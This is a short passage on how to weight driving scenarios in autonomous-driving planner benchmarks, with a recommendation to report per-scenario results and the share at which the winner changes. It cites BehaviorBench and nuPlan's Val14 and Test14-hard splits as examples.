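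Ideally, each scenario's weight matches how often a car meets that situation on real roads. When those shares are unknown, authors can publish the results for every scenario along with the share at which the winner changes, such as the 26% for Challenge. Readers who know the local traffic can then judge whether its share is above or below that figure. BehaviorBench partly does this by reporting its random and interactive scenes separately, as do the separate Val14 and Test14-hard scores on nuPlan.
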